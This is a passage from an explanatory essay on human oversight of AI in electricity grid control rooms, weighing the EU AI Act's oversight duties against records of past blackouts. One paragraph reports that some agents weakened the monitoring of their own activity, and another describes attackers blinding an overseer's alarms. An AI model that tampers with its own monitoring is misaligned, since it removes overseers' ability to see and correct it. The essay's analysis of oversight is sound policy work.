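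A grid can fail faster than anyone can react, as Spain's did, but engineers design it so that people don't have to react to the first failure. Protection relays and the N-1 rule should contain that failure, which gives operators time to restore the safety margin. An AI agent has no such margin unless somebody builds one, for instance by delaying irreversible actions or capping how much the agent may change in an hour.

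An overseer can also fail because there are too many actions to review. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, an overseer who reviews them all has 2.9 seconds for each. Suppose 1 percent of the actions are harmful and the overseer lets through 3.9 percent of those, the rate at which the West Point cadets followed bad advice. About four harmful actions would then get through every shift. In practice, nobody could check that carefully at that speed, so the overseer would have to rely on software to pick out the suspicious actions, as a grid operator relies on the alarm processor.

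Unlike a faulty meter, a language model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, and that explanation may not match how the model produced the answer. Some grid assistants, such as DrAgent, display step-by-step reasoning about a fault so that operators can inspect it. This helps if each step refers to a measurement or calculation that the operator can repeat. Otherwise, the detail may only make a bad recommendation more convincing.

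Unlike a power line, an agent may also be able to change the tools people use to monitor it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity. An agent's overseer therefore needs monitoring that the agent has no permission to alter, and a separate check that the monitoring still works, like the one NERC now requires for alarm processors.

Operators' experience is also a less reliable guide to AI than to other parts of the grid. A transmission line behaves much the same from one year to the next, so what an operator learns about it stays useful. An update to an AI model can change its behaviour overnight wherever people use it. Even without an update, a model can become outdated as the grid changes. ACAT had learned from one network with a fixed layout, so its developers would have had to retrain it for a grid with a new line. NERC's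 rules let operators approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring tools, but they may not cover an update that changes a tool's advice while leaving it running. TenneT introduces new plans in small batches that operators discuss first, which would also be a good way to introduce such updates.

In other respects, an agent is easier to supervise than a grid. Its owner can restrict its access, record everything it does and run it repeatedly in simulation before letting it act on real systems. The owner can also switch it off, whereas a grid operator can't pause the grid to work out what is wrong. But switching an agent off is only safe if its work can wait or someone else can do it. A grid study can usually wait until the next morning, but Swissgrid's operators must still be able to choose control energy themselves because its supply can't wait.

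## The EU AI Act's oversight duties tested against the blackout records

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which probably excludes most tools now used in grid control rooms. None of the blackout inquiries blamed an AI system. But their records contain detailed accounts of how oversight fails, so readers can use them to work out what the Act would have required if AI had been doing the same work.

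### Which grid tools count as high-risk

The Act lists safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. A tool meant only to assist users, improve performance or save effort has no safety function.

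The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), published in May, count a grid tool as high risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as a critical entity under a 2022 resilience directive. Grid companies, power producers and electricity exchanges can all be critical entities. The draft does not name the regional coordination centres that serve several European grid companies.

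The European Commission has also published draft examples, some of which resemble tools already in use.

| What the AI tool does | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts demand | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk, although errors could affect grid stability |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
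| Finds anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Apparently high-risk |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because operators check anomalies in order to make decisions about grid stability. A provider might be able to move a tool from one row to the other by rewording its description. GridOptions, TenneT's switching adviser, would probably not be high-risk under this approach because it recommends plans and leaves the rest to operators.

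There is a reasonable case for keeping the category small. If every forecasting tool were classed as high-risk, grid companies would put a lot of effort into documenting tools that can do little harm, and some companies would keep worse tools to avoid the paperwork.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is weak. It argues that a false warning does not cause an outage, but in Ohio the trouble came from warnings that never arrived. The Commission also describes a warning tool as only one of several safety measures, and under the draft guidelines, it matters whether a backup could prevent the harm. FirstEnergy had two backups, a second server and a reliability coordinator, but neither made up for the missing alarms.

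The amended definition may also be broader than the earlier draft. It still covers a component whose failure endangers people, whatever the component's purpose. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. The guidelines will not be law, but the authorities that enforce the Act will use them as a starting point.

### When the duties apply

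The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* moves that date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the duties were behind schedule.

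Even in 2029, a grid company could lawfully buy a tool that does not meet the oversight rules, because a provider that sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear from the recital on this exemption whether retraining an AI model counts as such a change. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

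### What the provider and deployer owe the overseer

Article 14 sets out the provider's oversight duties, and Article 26 sets out those of the deployer, which in a control room would be the grid company. The table compares both articles with the four questions about each blackout.

| Question | What the provider must enable the overseer to do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| What could they see? | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, detect anomalies and interpret its output | Monitor the system according to its instructions |
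| What could they do? | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely | Suspend use if the system may present a risk as the Act defines it |
| What were they authorised and trained to do? | Stay aware of automation bias | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
| How long did they have? | No specific duty | No specific duty |

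Neither article states how much time an overseer needs. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a person with two seconds to respond is not really able to override anything, or that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues to free up time. VDE, a German engineering association, expected the Commission to publish guidance on some of the deployer's duties in 2026.

The provider's duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider can choose between building a safeguard into the system and telling the deployer to supply one. In 2011 the software at the Imperial Irrigation District in California put a correct warning on a page that nobody had open. Under the Act, the provider of such software could argue that it met its duty by instructing operators to open the page.

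In 1977 Con Edison could have claimed to meet the requirement of authority, but it would have had more trouble with competence and support.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to report serious incidents immediately and to tell workers before it introduces a high-risk system at their workplace. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, longer than the 90 days for which North American reliability coordinators must keep some records. But the European panel took almost 11 months to report on the Iberian blackout, so an investigator who asked for the logs late in a similar inquiry could find that they had been deleted.

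The AI Act requires much less for tools that are not high-risk. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support it, and the European Parliament and Council added that they need not guarantee any particular level. Under the Act alone, a grid company could install an outage-warning tool without deciding who may act on its warnings.

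### Fines for companies and the overseer's own liability

A breach of Article 14 can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, a website about AI liability. A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces the same maximum. For large companies the higher figure applies, so a grid company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

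An operator who oversees an AI system for an employer is neither the provider nor the deployer, so regulators cannot fine the operator under the Act for poor oversight. A self-employed person who uses high-risk AI at work can be a deployer, but that hardly describes someone on shift at a grid company.

National law may still hold the operator responsible, because neither article gives overseers immunity from criminal charges, civil claims or dismissal. Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver in Tempe but not Uber, and a European prosecutor could make a similar choice if national law allowed it.

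Article 26 could help or hurt an operator in court. It requires the company to assign oversight to particular people, so a prosecutor could identify who was responsible for it. But it also requires the company to give those people proper training and authority, so an operator who never received them could point to the employer's breach.

Member states could protect overseers further, because the amended law leaves room for national laws more favourable to workers, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A state could use this clause to stop employers from dismissing an operator who overrode an AI system in good faith. The Task Force wanted similar protection for operators who shed load.

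### Alarms that stop silently

If FirstEnergy's alarm processor had been a high-risk AI system, Article 14 would have required its provider to enable operators to detect "dysfunctions", which plainly include a program stuck in a loop. On a fair reading, the provider would have had to supply some sign that the program was still producing alarms. But the article does not require this sign to be independent of the program, or to reach operators who aren't looking for it. NERC's alarm rule, by contrast, requires a monitor that notifies operators.

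FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell the operators. Article 26 requires companies to report to providers, distributors and authorities, but it does not specifically require them to tell their own overseers about a failure. The duty to give overseers "necessary support" might cover this, though a company would probably find that out only after an accident.

Technical standards could settle both points. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. Providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. In the meantime, the Spanish AI agency AESIA has issued a guideline on Article 14. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 also covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*), but following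 it does not bring the same legal presumption.

Standards also need to account for sabotage. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a computer system and looks for points where someone could attack it. An attacker who blocked the data going to an overseer could leave the screen showing no alarms, much as the software fault in Ohio did. A check that runs separately from the alarm system would help in both cases, provided the attacker couldn't disable it too.

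### Settings nobody disclosed

Article 14 deals fairly well with hidden behaviour inside an AI system, because it requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits. If the generator controls on Curaçao had been high-risk AI, their provider would have struggled to defend a command that changed voltage control without clearly indicating this to the operator.

The Act's duties are harder to apply to the South Australian case. The wind turbines could tolerate only a limited number of repeated voltage dips, and their owners' computer models left out that limit. An AI tool trained on those models would have had the same gap, and its provider could have described the tool honestly without mentioning the gap. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as they control the data, and AEMO did not control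 what manufacturers put in their turbines.

A standard for AI could require providers to state which equipment models a tool relies on, so that an overseer would know which of its results to doubt, but it could not make a wind farm disclose its settings. Rules for connecting power plants to the grid are better suited to that, as are the checks on relay settings that ENTSO-E's panel recommended after the Iberian blackout.

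### Authority split between organisations

A deployer can give its overseers only the authority it has. In 2006 RWE could probably have satisfied Article 26 in full. Its operators had good information and control of their own tools, but they needed E.ON's help to relieve the overloaded line. Article 26 leaves each deployer free to organise its own staff, but it does not require two deployers to decide who will combine their results or whose instruction prevails when they disagree.

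A European grid company's overseers could have every formal power and still depend on someone outside the company to act, as India's regional control centres did in 2012.

As a partial remedy, Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees an AI system and how, including when several organisations share the work. When they tried it on an AI hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. Neighbouring grid companies might find similar problems by completing the template together, but the Act does not require them to.

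### Events faster than a person can act

Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the AI system in a safe state. Nobody could have used one to save the Spanish grid in its last 38 seconds. Stopping equipment that protects a grid may also be the wrong response. If AI had been holding the voltage down and an operator had switched it off, the voltage would have risen faster.

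The Act does not forbid full automation. Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. Two people must check the match, with some exceptions. A fast automatic grid system can therefore be lawful, but "effectively overseen" must then mean something other than intervening during the event, and the article does not specify what.

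Sharma and Pursiainen sensibly propose that automatic systems with preset limits and fallbacks balance the grid within milliseconds and prevent cascades. People would approve high-consequence steps, such as restoring service, and set the goals and limits in a crisis. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report they cite, also covers putting safety functions that don't use AI around equipment that AI controls.

This approach depends on someone studying the automatic systems' wider effects beforehand, which Southern California Edison had not done for its scheme at San Onofre. An overseer who takes over such a scheme on a night shift has little chance of finding the flaw in time.

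### A comparison with North American rules

NERC's main standard for running the grid, TOP-001-6, applies regardless of what software a company uses. A grid company can't avoid duties such as assessing its grid every half hour by describing a tool as an aid to efficiency. Those duties address what went wrong at E.ON much more directly than anything in Articles 14 and 26.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Act also has to cover uses such as hiring and border control, and European grid companies have separate electricity rules to follow. The Act also deals with bad advice better than NERC's standards on monitoring tools, which mostly cover whether the tools and their data are good enough to use. A tool that works perfectly can still recommend the wrong switch, and Article 14 at least requires that the overseer be able to refuse the recommendation.

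### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green made the main case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. In Green's view, requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security, makes flawed systems look legitimate, and lets the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility.

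After the Ohio blackout, FirstEnergy and GE stressed how much was available to the operators, which fits this criticism. Article 26 could encourage more such statements, because after an accident a company could cite training certificates and a signed description of the overseer's powers.

But people can sometimes oversee these systems well, as Con Edison's operators showed in the storm of September 1977. The company had prepared the grid better by then, which supports the view that people can do this work if someone has given them a margin and a procedure.

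A defender of the Act could also reply that it does not rely on overseers alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy. A provider cannot lawfully sell an unreliable system and leave a person to catch its mistakes. This answers part of Green's objection, as long as authorities enforce the other requirements.

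Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The Act requires less. Its list of uses includes electricity, but only the biometric uses on that list currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Parliament and Council, so the provider of a grid tool judges for itself whether people can oversee it effectively.

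Public review suits an algorithm that decides welfare claims better than a switching tool, whose details could help an attacker. It is more practical to require evidence that oversight works before a tool is used. Grid companies already train operators on simulators, where they could freeze an AI tool's alarms or give it a wrong limit, then record how many operators noticed and how long they took. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Large blackouts are too rare for companies to measure that directly, so they would have to rely on simulated failures.

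### Specifying the overseer's job

A company can test oversight only if it has decided what the overseer should do. The template by Gaube and colleagues covers which signals overseers receive, at what threshold they must act, whether they may halt the system and whom they should tell. It also covers how the monitoring tools themselves might fail, a question FirstEnergy needed to ask about its alarms.

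The template separates people who correct individual outputs in real time from those who study the system over a longer period and can have it redesigned. A third group checks compliance with laws and contracts. In South Australia, only people with time to question the wind farms' models could have found the turbine limits before the storm, so assigning another person to watch the screens that afternoon would not have helped.

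Gaube and colleagues applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis as well as hiring. In each case it helped clarify who was responsible and what support they needed. These were exercises on paper, so they are not evidence that the template prevents accidents.

The workshops run by Faas and colleagues show that oversight can work poorly when the job is loosely defined. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know where the AI was likely to be wrong, to contribute something meaningful and to exchange views with other overseers. Faas and colleagues turned these needs into 12 design considerations, several of which concern motivation. Article 26 does not mention motivation, although an overseer who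 finds the job pointless is unlikely to keep doing it well.

After an accident, a written description of the job could also show that an operator had neglected a clear duty, or that the company had assigned a task there was never enough time to do.
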